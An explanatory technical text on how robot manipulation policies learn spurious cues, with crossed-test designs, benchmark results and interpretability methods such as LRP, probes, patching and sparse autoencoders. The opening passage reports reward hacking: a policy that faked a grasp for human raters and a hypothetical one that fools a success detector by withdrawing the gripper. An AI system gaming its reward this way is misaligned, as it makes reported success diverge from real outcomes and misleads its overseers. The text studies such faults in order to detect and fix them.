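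In 2017, Christiano and colleagues described a well-known early case in their work on learning from human preferences. People compared pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and a model trained on their choices supplied the score. In one simulated task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The policy instead learned to place the hand between the object and the camera, so that the hand only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

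The same could happen in the two-tray cell. Suppose the gripper has withdrawn in every picture of a finished job and is still above the fixture in every picture of an unfinished one. The detector may learn to classify pictures by the gripper's position alone. If the policy tries to place the part, it finishes in time and is rewarded in 70% of attempts, but if it withdraws at once without placing anything, it is rewarded every time. As the policy learns this, the recorded success rate rises from 70% to 100% while the true rate falls from 70% to zero. A held-out test of the detector wouldn't have revealed the problem, because no labelled picture showed a withdrawn gripper and an empty fixture.

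The success detector can also cause errors when the robot isn't learning by trial and error. At Neuromeka, the success signal fired while a cable was only momentarily in place. The detector can also skew the search for causes. De Haan and colleagues had exact scores from their simulators, but on a real robot the scores might have to come from a success detector, and the search would then favour whichever mask the detector scores highest.

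A wrong cue in the detector needs a different remedy from one in the policy. The policy that withdraws its gripper may be using all its inputs correctly to earn the score it was trained on, and more practice with the same detector will strengthen that behaviour. The engineer first has to correct the detector, either by labelling pictures of the false successes as failures or by adding a measurement that appearance alone can't satisfy, such as the weight in the fixture, and then retrain the policy with the corrected score. As the policy changes, it may reach situations that the detector wasn't trained on, so the engineer also has to update the labelled pictures.

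The policy in Liu and colleagues' empty-gripper case ignores the outcome of the grasp, so a better detector would not change what it has learned. The robot needs different training data, or a scheduler that reads a sensor in the fingers and sends it back to "pick". An engineer can find out which fault a cell has by having a person inspect a sample of the attempts that the detector marked as successes. If many of them are failures, the detector is at fault. If the detector reports failures correctly and the robot keeps making them, the engineer should look for the cause in the policy.

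## Testing whether a robot relies on a cue

An engineer can test whether a policy follows the instruction or the tray colour by putting the parts for each job in the other job's usual tray.

### Designing a crossed test

1. List the suspected cues. Anything that differed between the recordings of one job and those of another belongs on the list. In the two-tray cell, that means the tray colour and whatever else changed overnight, such as the daylight, the exact camera angle or the arm's starting pose.
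2. Choose a cue and pair each job with each of its values, using only values that occurred in training. A red tray would test how the policy copes with an unfamiliar colour, which is a different question.
3. Define the outcomes before the first trial. Here, a trial is a success if the part ends up in the instructed fixture within the time limit, a shortcut if the gripper takes it to the other fixture, and an ordinary failure in all other cases.
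4. Mark 20 starting positions for the part and use each of them once in every pairing.
5. Run the trials in blocks of four, one from each pairing, and shuffle the order within each block. If all the crossed trials took place in the afternoon, a change in the daylight or a worn gripper pad could explain the result.
6. Count the three outcomes separately for each pairing.

Two jobs and two tray colours make four pairings, or 80 trials at 20 per pairing. Gerigk and colleagues used the same layout for the cups on their physical robot. The table shows results an engineer might expect from three policies. Each cell gives the number of successes, shortcuts and ordinary failures in 20 trials.

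| Job and tray | Sound policy | Shortcut policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left fixture, blue tray (as in training) | 19, 0, 1 | 19, 0, 1 | 11, 0, 9 |
| Right fixture, grey tray (as in training) | 19, 0, 1 | 19, 0, 1 | 12, 0, 8 |
| Left fixture, grey tray (crossed) | 18, 0, 2 | 1, 18, 1 | 12, 1, 7 |
| Right fixture, blue tray (crossed) | 19, 0, 1 | 0, 19, 1 | 11, 0, 9 |

In the familiar pairings, the sound policy and the shortcut policy each succeed 38 times out of 40. In the crossed pairings, the sound policy succeeds 37 times and the shortcut policy only once. The shortcut policy's shortcut rate there is 37 out of 40, or 92.5%. The weak policy succeeds 23 times out of 40 in both kinds of pairing and takes the part to the wrong fixture only once. It usually fails by dropping the part or running out of time, so it needs more practice, not different trays. An engineer who recorded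 only success in crossed trials would see that two of the policies do badly but not that they need different repairs.

Trips to the wrong fixture in the familiar pairings also matter, because a policy that makes this mistake in 8 of 40 familiar trials and 8 of 40 crossed ones is mixing up the two jobs for some reason other than the tray. Each pairing needs its own count. A policy that always goes left, whatever the tray or the instruction, has a shortcut rate of 50% when the two crossed pairings are averaged, but separate counts would show that it never completes a right-fixture job with either tray.

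A policy can also do well in familiar pairings and badly in crossed ones even when it isn't following the cue, as SmolVLA did when the camera angles were swapped.

Testing every combination of several cues soon becomes impractical. Five cues with two values each have 32 combinations. Testing each combination with two jobs makes 64 pairings, or 1,280 trials at 20 trials each. An engineer can save time by first setting all five cues to the values that accompanied the other job. If the robot still does what the instruction asks, none of the five has much control over it. If it does the other job, the engineer can then cross the cues one at a time.

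### Cheaper checks

Some rougher checks take only an hour or two. The simplest is to leave the instruction blank. A policy that depends on the instruction then has no basis for choosing a fixture, so its choice shouldn't vary with the tray. If the robot still goes left for every blue tray and right for every grey one, it has learned the link between tray and job. But it might follow a clear instruction that contradicts the tray, so the engineer should then run a crossed test.

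Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran this check on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks from the camera-angle experiments. Without an instruction, average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. In Goal, one of LIBERO's four task suites, none of the three models got above about 10%. All the Goal tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In the other suites, the policy can often infer the task from the scene, so success there is poor evidence that it uses the instruction.

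Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also removed the instructions in *LIBERO-Plus*. They too found that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs them in the Object suite, but they saw a large drop only in the Long suite, where Fang and colleagues measured 85%. Fang and colleagues' pattern is easier to explain, because the tasks in the Goal suite share a scene.

A contradictory instruction is more revealing. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in scenes that contained both, and made similar changes to the instructions for other tasks. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

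To check for a memorised position, an engineer can move the part a few centimetres and watch where the gripper closes. Fei and colleagues found that extra objects on the table made little difference to five of their ten models, but that moving the target object reduced success sharply. The engineer can also remove the part. A robot that still goes through the whole motion isn't using its view of the part to decide whether to act.

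Hanging a plain cloth behind the work area tests whether the policy needs anything in the background. If the success rate drops, the cloth itself may be the cause, so the check is worth repeating with a cloth of another colour. If the rate stays the same, the policy may still follow a misleading background, because the cloth removes the cue without contradicting it.

Blacking out a camera's picture also tests whether a robot relies on that camera. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's picture with a black image, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials using the wrist camera. Their success rates were close to zero when both pictures were black.

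### How many trials are enough

A success rate from 20 trials is only a rough estimate. If a robot succeeds 18 times out of 20, the *95% confidence interval* for its true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. A robot with a true rate at the lower limit would succeed 18 or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, and one at the upper limit would succeed 18 or fewer times in only 2.5%. For the 322 successes in 324 operations at Neuromeka, the interval is about 97.8% to 99.9%. This assumes that the operations were independent, but each motor was used for three of them, so the real uncertainty is probably a little larger.

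Seeing no shortcuts at all doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true shortcut rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a robot never uses the shortcut in 40 crossed trials, the rate at which it does so could still be about 7.5%. An engineer needs 300 crossed trials with no shortcuts to be confident that the rate is below 1%.

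A strong shortcut takes far fewer trials to detect. If the robot takes the part to the wrong fixture in each of the first five crossed trials, the engineer can stop. A robot that followed the shortcut half the time would do this in only one of 32 five-trial tests on average, and a robot that followed it less often would do so even more rarely.

Moderate differences are the hardest to judge. Suppose success falls from 19 out of 20 in familiar pairings to 14 out of 20 in crossed ones. By a standard test, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time even if the tray had no effect. With twice as many trials and the same success rates (38 out of 40 and 28 out of 40), the figure would be about 0.6%.

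### LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO

Researchers have built ready-made *perturbation suites*, which take tasks a robot can already do and change one feature at a time. LIBERO-Plus, from Fei and colleagues, makes seven kinds of change to LIBERO. These are some of their success rates, in per cent:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
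| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The four models perform almost equally on the unchanged tasks but very differently under a new viewpoint. Some of the changes move the camera up to twice as far away or swing it round by tens of degrees, much more than a knock from a passing trolley would move it, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. A factory should therefore test the changes it expects in its own cell.

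Changes can also reduce success more in combination than their separate effects predict. If two changes act independently, and one leaves 80% of the successes and the other 60%, together they should leave 48%. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition, and the results were consistently worse than independence would predict. A robot that passes each test separately may therefore still fail when the lamp and the camera have both changed.

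Later models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall LIBERO-Plus score of 87.8% for its own policy and 85.7% for π0.5, although changes of viewpoint remain a problem for its policy. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another policy, ABot-M0, scored 80.0% across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants with no additional training, compared with 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO.

LIBERO-Plus doesn't measure a shortcut rate, so a policy may score low because it relies on a misleading cue or because it can't cope with unfamiliar images. A high score doesn't show that the policy follows the instruction either, because most of the changes leave the original task as the obvious thing to do in the scene, and a policy that ignores the instruction can still succeed. This may be why rewording the instruction had the second smallest average effect of the seven changes, after changing the background.

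*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) introduced a similar set of tests that also changes the task. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), its official protocol has four kinds of change: object, position, semantic and task. For each kind, the robot gets 20 trials on each of the ten tasks in a suite. A score of 50% from those 200 trials has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

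Kim (2026) reports in *ROBOGATE*, a paper on testing robots before deployment, that models' success rates fell from above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark to almost zero on LIBERO-PRO. *LIBERO-PRO* attributes the original high scores largely to rote memorisation. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that LIBERO-PRO uses inputs outside LIBERO's training distribution, so a drop might only reflect weak generalisation. Weak generalisation doesn't fully explain why a robot would carry out the old task after the instruction has changed, so it helps to record what the robot does when it fails.

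### Instructions that conflict with the scene

Fang and colleagues recorded exactly that. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but asks for a different task that is also possible there. CF stands for "counterfactual", their term for an instruction that departs from the task the robot practised in that scene. The benchmark has 50 tasks, and the researchers scored both the instructed task and the original one:

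| Model | Completed the instructed task | Completed the original task | Touched the instructed object | Touched the original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 30.8% | 65.6% |

The second column works like a shortcut rate. OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task instead of the instructed one in almost four out of five trials, so its near-zero score on the instructed tasks isn't due to clumsiness. π0.5 also usually did the original task, despite its high score on LIBERO-Plus. The two columns for touching can add up to more than 100% because a robot may touch both objects in one trial.

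The first column is harder to interpret because the robots had rarely or never practised the instructed tasks during fine-tuning, so they might have failed some of them even without a distraction. To separate the effect of the distraction from that of limited practice, Fang and colleagues repeated one group of 15 tasks after removing the original object from the scene. Average success doubled from 20% to 40%. The object's presence therefore accounted for a good part of the failures, but the robots still failed often without it.

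The same behaviour appeared on a physical robot arm controlled by π0.5. In one scene with three identical cups, the robot received 20 demonstrations of the task with the middle cup and one with each of the others. It then touched the correct cup in two of ten trials when told to use the left cup, and in three of ten when told to use the right. Two out of ten is compatible with any true rate from about 3% to 56%, so these trials show that the problem exists but don't measure it precisely.

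### Flaws in LIBERO

LIBERO scores can overstate what a robot has learned. Jiang and colleagues built a small network with no language encoder and no pretraining on robot data, and gave it a code for each task instead of the written instruction. It came within one percentage point of the best published score in three of LIBERO's four suites and reached 92.4% in the fourth, where the best score was 98.8%. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, it scored 18.8%, compared with a best score of 79.2%.

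The researchers tuned the network separately for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions, which inflates its score. The result shows that a robot can score highly on LIBERO without understanding any of the instruction, though it may still need to know its task, since this network received the task's code. A buyer who needs a robot to handle new instructions should ask for other evidence.

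Many reported improvements on LIBERO are also too small to interpret. Jiang and colleagues calculated that significance could be proven from the published averages for only 19.8% of claims to a new best score. Some of the other improvements may be real, but proving it would require results for individual tasks and trials.

The researchers also tried changes that stay within the training data, to avoid the objection they had raised against LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO. In CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot gets chains of five instructions, the blocks' starting positions vary during training but are fixed during the test. When the researchers drew new test positions from the training range, the average number of instructions completed by the policy X-VLA fell from 4.17 to 3.14. The new positions were no less familiar than those in training, so the policy must have fitted the fixed test positions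 too closely.

In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues found a related fault in LIBERO's Object suite. The task files let the target object start anywhere in a 5 × 5 cm square. But across the starting layouts supplied with the benchmark, its position varies by at most 1.9 cm, and in six of the ten tasks it doesn't vary at all.

One experiment tested whether a robot needed to see the object by running a simple program that used no camera and looked up the object's usual position. On one task, the program succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with the supplied positions, but only 10 of 30 when the object's position actually varied within its square. When it received the true position, it succeeded in all 30 trials, so the new positions weren't harder to reach.

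The trials ran in pairs that shared all settings except the object's position. In 17 pairs, the program succeeded only with the supplied position, and in two only with the new one. If the change had made no difference, each of these 19 pairs would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of

2 × (1 + 19 + 171) / 2¹⁹ ≈ 0.0007

The engineer in the two-tray cell can make the same calculation, because every starting position occurs once in each pairing. The experiment covers only one task and doesn't show that any trained policy exploits the fault. But it does give factories an easy way to check their own tests, by recording where the part starts in each trial. If all the positions are within a few millimetres of each other, a robot that ignores its cameras could pass.

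### Searching near the edge of safe conditions

Friction, weight and brightness vary continuously, unlike the tray's colour, which is either blue or grey. An engineer therefore needs to know how far they can change before the robot starts to fail. The engineer learns little from trials far from that point because the outcome is almost certain in advance. A trial with a 99% chance of success provides about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a trial with a 50% chance.

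ROBOGATE, the system in Kim's paper, searches for the boundary in simulation. Kim works for AgentAI, a company in Seoul, and tested a scripted pick-and-place program, not a learned policy. The search has two stages:

1. Spread trials evenly over the whole range of conditions. Kim ran 10,000 for each of two robot arms. For the arm with a two-fingered gripper, eight conditions varied, including friction, weight, object size and the number of obstacles.
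2. Divide the range of each continuous condition into ten parts and keep those where the robot succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. Then run more trials where the kept ranges overlap. Kim ran another 10,000 with the two-fingered gripper, many of them with heavy, slippery objects.

From the results for that gripper, Kim fitted a formula for the friction μ at which an object of m kilograms has a 50% chance of success:

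μ = (1.469 + 0.419 m) / (3.691 − 1.400 m)

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction of about 0.43. For a 1 kg object, the formula gives about 0.82 but Kim's text gives 0.62, so anyone using the boundary should recalculate it from the data.

The evidence that the second stage helps is weak. Adding its trials improved a failure-prediction model's AUROC from 75.4% to 78.0%. But the second stage also doubled the amount of data, and Kim didn't compare it with another 10,000 evenly spread trials. Only 31% of the second-stage trials landed in the intended zone, fewer than the roughly 40% Kim expected from even sampling within the narrowed ranges.

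Kim also tested seven VLAs on 68 industrial scenarios in the same simulator. None of them ever succeeded, while the scripted program succeeded every time. One of the seven was a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 that had scored 97.65% on a LIBERO suite in a different simulator. Kim attributes the failures to differences between the simulators and rules out a fault in the test setup because the scripted program worked. But that program probably doesn't need the camera images or the step that converts a model's outputs into movements, so a fault in either could have gone unnoticed. Since the models failed even under ordinary conditions, the result doesn't show which feature misled them.

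Kim's criteria for approving a robot include a success rate of at least 92% and no collisions. GR00T had no collisions in 68 trials, but by the 3/n rule its true collision rate could still be as high as about 4%.

The two-stage search could also test whether a robot relies on a cue such as camera angle. An engineer could keep the instruction fixed and turn the camera in steps from one job's usual angle to the other's, running five trials at each step. More trials at smaller steps, around the angle where the robot begins to do the wrong job, would show how far the camera can move safely. At one trial a minute, Kim's 30,000 trials would take a physical robot 500 hours, so most of a large search has to run in simulation, and the engineer would then need to confirm the limit in the real cell.

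### Cues that nobody thought to cross

A crossed test can reveal reliance only on cues that someone has listed. Suppose that during both the demonstrations and the tests, the operator in the two-tray cell clips a card whose colour indicates the job to the work table, in view of the camera. A policy that relies on the card will succeed in all four pairings of job and tray, so its results will look like those of the sound policy in the results table until the plant stops using the cards.

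The engineer may notice the card by laying camera images from the two jobs side by side and asking someone who didn't record the demonstrations to point out every difference. It also helps to have another shift run some of the trials, with its own trays, lighting and habits. If the robot then fails more often or does the wrong job, something the first team kept constant must matter, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

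## Finding which cue it is

If the robot in the two-tray cell goes to the wrong fixture and crossed tests show that the tray colour doesn't matter, the engineer has to look for another cue. Some methods for finding it need only images and a model to run them through, while others need the model's internal values or the training data. Some methods work only if someone names a possible cue first.

### Heatmaps of influential pixels

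The simplest method is to cover part of an image and measure how much the output changes. A program slides a grey square across a photograph of a casting and records how far the probability of "cracked" falls at each position. Colouring the positions by the size of the fall gives a *heatmap*. For a policy, the program records how much the proposed movement changes. The method works even on a commercial product whose internals are hidden, because it needs only inputs and outputs. However, the grey square makes the image differ from those the model was trained on, which may itself change the output. If two cues carry the same information, covering only one may change nothing.

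If the engineer has the model's parameters, *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) produces a heatmap in one pass backwards through the network. It divides the output among the units that contributed to it, then divides each unit's share among the units in the layer before, and so on down to the pixels. With z_jk for what unit j contributes to unit k, and R for a unit's share, or *relevance*, the basic rule is

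R_j = Σ_k ( z_jk / Σ_i z_ik ) R_k

If a unit has a relevance of 8 and received an input of 3 from one unit and 1 from another, the first gets 6 of that relevance and the second gets 2.

A heatmap explains only one decision, and ten thousand heatmaps are too many for a person to study one by one. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones, so that a person only has to look at a few from each group. In the paper's best-known case, an image classifier recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. When the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse".

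Grouping works well here because the tag is always in the same corner. It suits a fixed inspection camera better than a robot's wrist camera, where the same card or lamp appears in a different place in every frame.

### A defect detector that relied on fine noise

Kauffmann and colleagues used LRP to examine an industrial inspection model. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute to which several of them belong, reports that the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The figures here are from the preprint.

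The D2Neighbors detector scores a product by how much its photograph differs, pixel by pixel, from the most similar photographs of good products. It did surprisingly well on five categories of MVTec AD (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), with an F1 score above 0.9 when calculated over whole products rather than pixels.

The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but a considerable part of the score came from the background, because the squared distance adds up the squared difference at every pixel. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels that each differ by 0.5 from the nearest good image, while the other 50,000 pixels each differ by 0.01. The defect adds 25 to the score and the background adds 5, although no single background pixel looks unusual.

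To find out what in the background was responsible, the researchers rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine pixel-by-pixel alternation. This doesn't change the score, but it lets LRP divide it among patterns as well as pixels. For example, if two neighbouring pixels differ from the good image by 3 and 1, the squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10. That difference is the sum of a shift of 2 in both pixels, which contributes 2² + 2² = 8, and an alternation of +1 and −1, which contributes 1² + 1² = 2. In the real images, the background's contribution came mostly from the finest patterns, which had nothing to do with defects.

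The researchers then replaced the program that shrinks the photographs to the 224 by 224 pixels the detector takes, a change that a software update might also make. The first program kept some pixels and dropped the rest, which preserves fine noise. The new one blended neighbouring pixels, which gives a better picture but removed the noise. That noise had been adding to every score, so without it more defective products fell below the threshold, and the detector missed 26% of them instead of 4%.

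These are the average F1 scores for several detectors, including PatchCore, the memory-bank method:

| Detector | Original shrinking | Smoother shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

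The invented defect above helps explain the second row. With absolute differences, the defect adds 50 to the score and the background adds 500. With fourth powers, the background makes up almost none of the score, yet that version still lost eight points, so background noise is probably not the whole explanation.

Adding a blur step in front of the detector removed the finest patterns before the comparison. This restored almost all of the lost performance and slightly improved performance under the original conditions. A plant that looks for hairline scratches should still check how the blur affects them.

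Kauffmann and colleagues blame the design of the detector, which has nothing to filter out fine noise. The detector never trained on defects, so its training data couldn't link the noise to them, and more photographs of good products wouldn't have solved the problem. The published heatmaps are for D2Neighbors, so the evidence that PatchCore has the same weakness comes from how it responded to the new shrinking program and the blur.

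They found a different cue in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a text logo in the corner. When they added a logo to every test picture, CLIP's accuracy at classifying eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Many VLAs also have image encoders trained on captions, so a printed label on a tray is worth checking as a possible wrong cue, although this study didn't include any robots.

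### What heatmaps miss

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's parameters with random ones and found that some popular heatmap methods still produced almost the same heatmaps. Those heatmaps can't have shown what the model had learned. An engineer can run the same check on any heatmap tool and discard the tool if its heatmaps hardly change.

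*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) trained models to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know about it. The explanation methods it tested did badly, especially with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model didn't use.

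The inspection study is a partial answer, since LRP led to fine noise that nobody can see. But the ordinary heatmaps had shown only an unexplained contribution from the background, and someone then had to think to look at wave patterns. The strongest evidence was that the detector failed when the program used to shrink the images was changed.

Heatmaps are harder still to interpret when the policy controls a robot. In the two-tray cell, even a sound policy has to look at the tray, because the part is in it. A bright patch over the tray can be a reason to run a crossed test, but it doesn't show whether the policy is using the tray's colour to choose the fixture or its edges to guide the gripper.

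### Reading a cue from the model's internal values

A network calculates many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between its input and its output. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers, trained to predict something such as the tray colour. If the probe predicts the colour correctly in recordings it hasn't seen, the activations contain information about the colour.

Detecting a cue with a probe doesn't prove that the policy uses it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) trained probes on five VLAs to identify what kind of instruction the model had received, such as a correct one, a blank one or one that named the wrong object. The probes were right more than 99% of the time, but the robots often behaved as if the instruction made no difference. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

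The same is true of unwanted cues. After Gerigk and colleagues retrained their models with task scrubbing, new probes could still identify the task from the image part of the models, even though most of the models no longer followed the camera angle. A backbone trained on millions of pictures will represent the colour of almost anything in view, so a probe that can read the tray colour does not by itself indicate a problem.

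A probe's failure to read a cue is more informative, but it isn't conclusive, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) examines how well linear readouts work across VLAs. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds that probes alone don't provide a common set of features for comparing models.

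### The action margin

Gerigk and colleagues developed a measure that is closer to behaviour. It compares the activations that produce the robot's movement in a crossed situation with those in the familiar ones. For the two-tray cell, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take the first camera image of every demonstration. Run the blue-tray images through the policy with the instruction "left" and the grey-tray images with "right", and average the final activations of the action-producing part for each pairing.
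2. Run the grey-tray images again with the instruction "left". Call the resulting activations h.
3. Measure how far h is from the average for "left, blue", which shares its instruction (c_task), and from the average for "right, grey", which shares its tray (c_cue).
4. Calculate the *action margin*:

m = ( ‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

5. Do the same for blue trays with the instruction "right", and average the results.

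The margin lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the policy's internal state is closer to the state for the cue, and negative when it is closer to the state for the instruction. Suppose the activations are only two numbers, with c_task at (0, 0) and c_cue at (4, 0). If h is at (4, 3), its distance is 5 from c_task and 3 from c_cue, so m = (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5, and the robot will probably follow the tray. If h is at (0, 3), m is −0.5.

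The robot doesn't have to move for any of this, and the engineer doesn't need new recordings, because the crossed situations combine existing images with the other job's instruction. (The ten demonstrations with the rare tray need sorting out first.)

Gerigk and colleagues calculated the margin for seven models at three differences in camera angle and compared these 21 values with the shortcut rates in simulation. *Kendall's tau*, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.83 on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). If there were no ties, this would mean the two measures put about 92% of pairs in the same order.

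The 21 values aren't fully independent, since each model appears three times, and they all come from the same two tasks and the same kind of cue. The margin predicts only whether a robot will follow the cue, not whether it will succeed. It can therefore help decide, with little effort, which of several trained policies or suspected cues to test first, provided that somebody has named the cues.

### Blocking and swapping internal signals

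The action margin shows which way a policy leans, but not which input is responsible. In a transformer, each part of the calculation draws on the others through an operation called *attention*. *Attention knockout* blocks one of these connections at one layer, for example the one from the images to the action. Gerigk and colleagues then calculated the margin again:

Δm = m_full − m_knockout

Suppose the margin is normally 0.5. If it falls to 0.1 when the program blocks the images, Δm is +0.4, so the images were pushing the action towards the cue. If it rises to 0.8 when the program blocks the instruction, Δm is −0.3, so the instruction was counteracting the shortcut. Comparisons like these traced the shortcut to early layers and, in SmolVLA, its correction to later ones.

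A picture of where a policy's attention goes is weak evidence of what controls its movements. The researchers also trained some models to attend less to the images. By one of their measures, the instruction then had more than nine times as much influence on the action as the cue did, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79%.

#### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces activations instead of blocking them. A program runs the policy on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as whether the tray is blue or grey, and saves the activations from both runs. It then repeats the grey-tray run with one layer's activations copied from the blue-tray run. If the robot's movement switches from the right-hand fixture to the left-hand one, that layer carries the influence of the tray's color.

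In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. In GR00T, reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects on the predicted action but hardly changed the overall pattern of activations. An engineer who looks only for large internal differences could therefore miss a small one that strongly affects the action.

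Patching needs a separate run for every layer and position. A faster method, *attribution patching*, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. Its estimates closely matched the real effects for GR00T, but not for π0.5, so its results need checking on each new model.

#### Movements tied to fixed positions

Grant and colleagues extended patching to whole episodes. They saved a policy's activations during one task, then inserted them at every step while the same policy ran in a different scene with a different instruction. Across 1,968 pairs of tasks, π0.5 moved as it had in the recorded task 99.6% of the time. The rate was about the same for X-VLA, but only 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

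They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm. Activations from the other task made the arm do that task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size had this effect in 1 of 48 trials. They then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed the gripper there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements to fixed positions in the workspace and that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker. The activations came from the last two of 18 layers in the action expert, the part that generates movements, so replacing them is similar to replaying the recorded commands, which would also take the arm to the old position. Without the replacement, the arm went to the object's new position, so the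 policy could evidently use its cameras to find the object.

The study gives better evidence about where a fault lies. In four of the five VLAs, changing the backbone's activations at the instruction's position was enough to make the robot choose the right task with no instruction, while random changes and changes taken from the wrong task were not. The fault is therefore more likely to be in the backbone's activations if the robot does the wrong task, and in the action expert if it does the right task in the wrong place.

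### Features tied to memorised demonstrations

Probes and patching both start from a suspect. A *sparse autoencoder* can turn up cues that nobody has named. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. With x for the activations and z for the strengths of the features:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x))

x̂ = W_dec z

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the two tables of weights, W_enc and W_dec, to make the rebuilt activations x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something a person can recognise.

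Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. Each autoencoder for π0.5's backbone had 2,048 features, with at most 100 active at once. People could interpret 95 of 120 sampled features. One feature became active whenever the robot grasped or placed an object, in nearly every LIBERO episode. Another normally became active just before a grasp, and strengthening it made the robot hover above the object. But most features, which the researchers call memorised, stayed active throughout a single demonstration or a few from the same scene.

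To classify all the features, they measured how many episodes each appeared in, how often it switched on, how strong it became and how long it stayed on. They labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand for each dataset and fitted a formula to them.

| Model and training data | Features | Memorised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 9,389 | 99.6% |
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 7,175 | 97.4% |
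| π0.5 backbone, DROID | 6,649 | 89.2% |

DROID is much more varied than LIBERO, so the order fits the idea that varied data leads to less memorising. The percentages themselves are less reliable, because a feature that recognises chess pieces anywhere would still look memorised if only one episode in a hundred contained them.

The formula also differs between the two datasets. A feature might appear in 40% of episodes, switch on an average of 1.5 times in each, have an average peak strength of 0.5 and stay on for 30% of the episode each time. The LIBERO formula would give it a 38% chance of being general and the DROID formula would give it 53%, so with a 50% cut-off it would count as memorised in LIBERO but general in DROID. This difference could explain some of the gap between the two datasets' results. Swann and colleagues advise comparing the percentages with one another instead of taking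 them at face value.

For the two-tray cell, the useful part is the search for features that differ between the jobs. Grant and colleagues rank features by the difference in their average strength between two groups of recordings, divided by its usual variation and multiplied by how often the feature is active. An engineer can apply this ranking to the left-fixture and right-fixture recordings, then look at the frames where each top feature is strongest. If those frames have nothing in common except a coloured card clipped to the table, the card may be the wrong cue. Some of the top features will represent the instruction, as they should.

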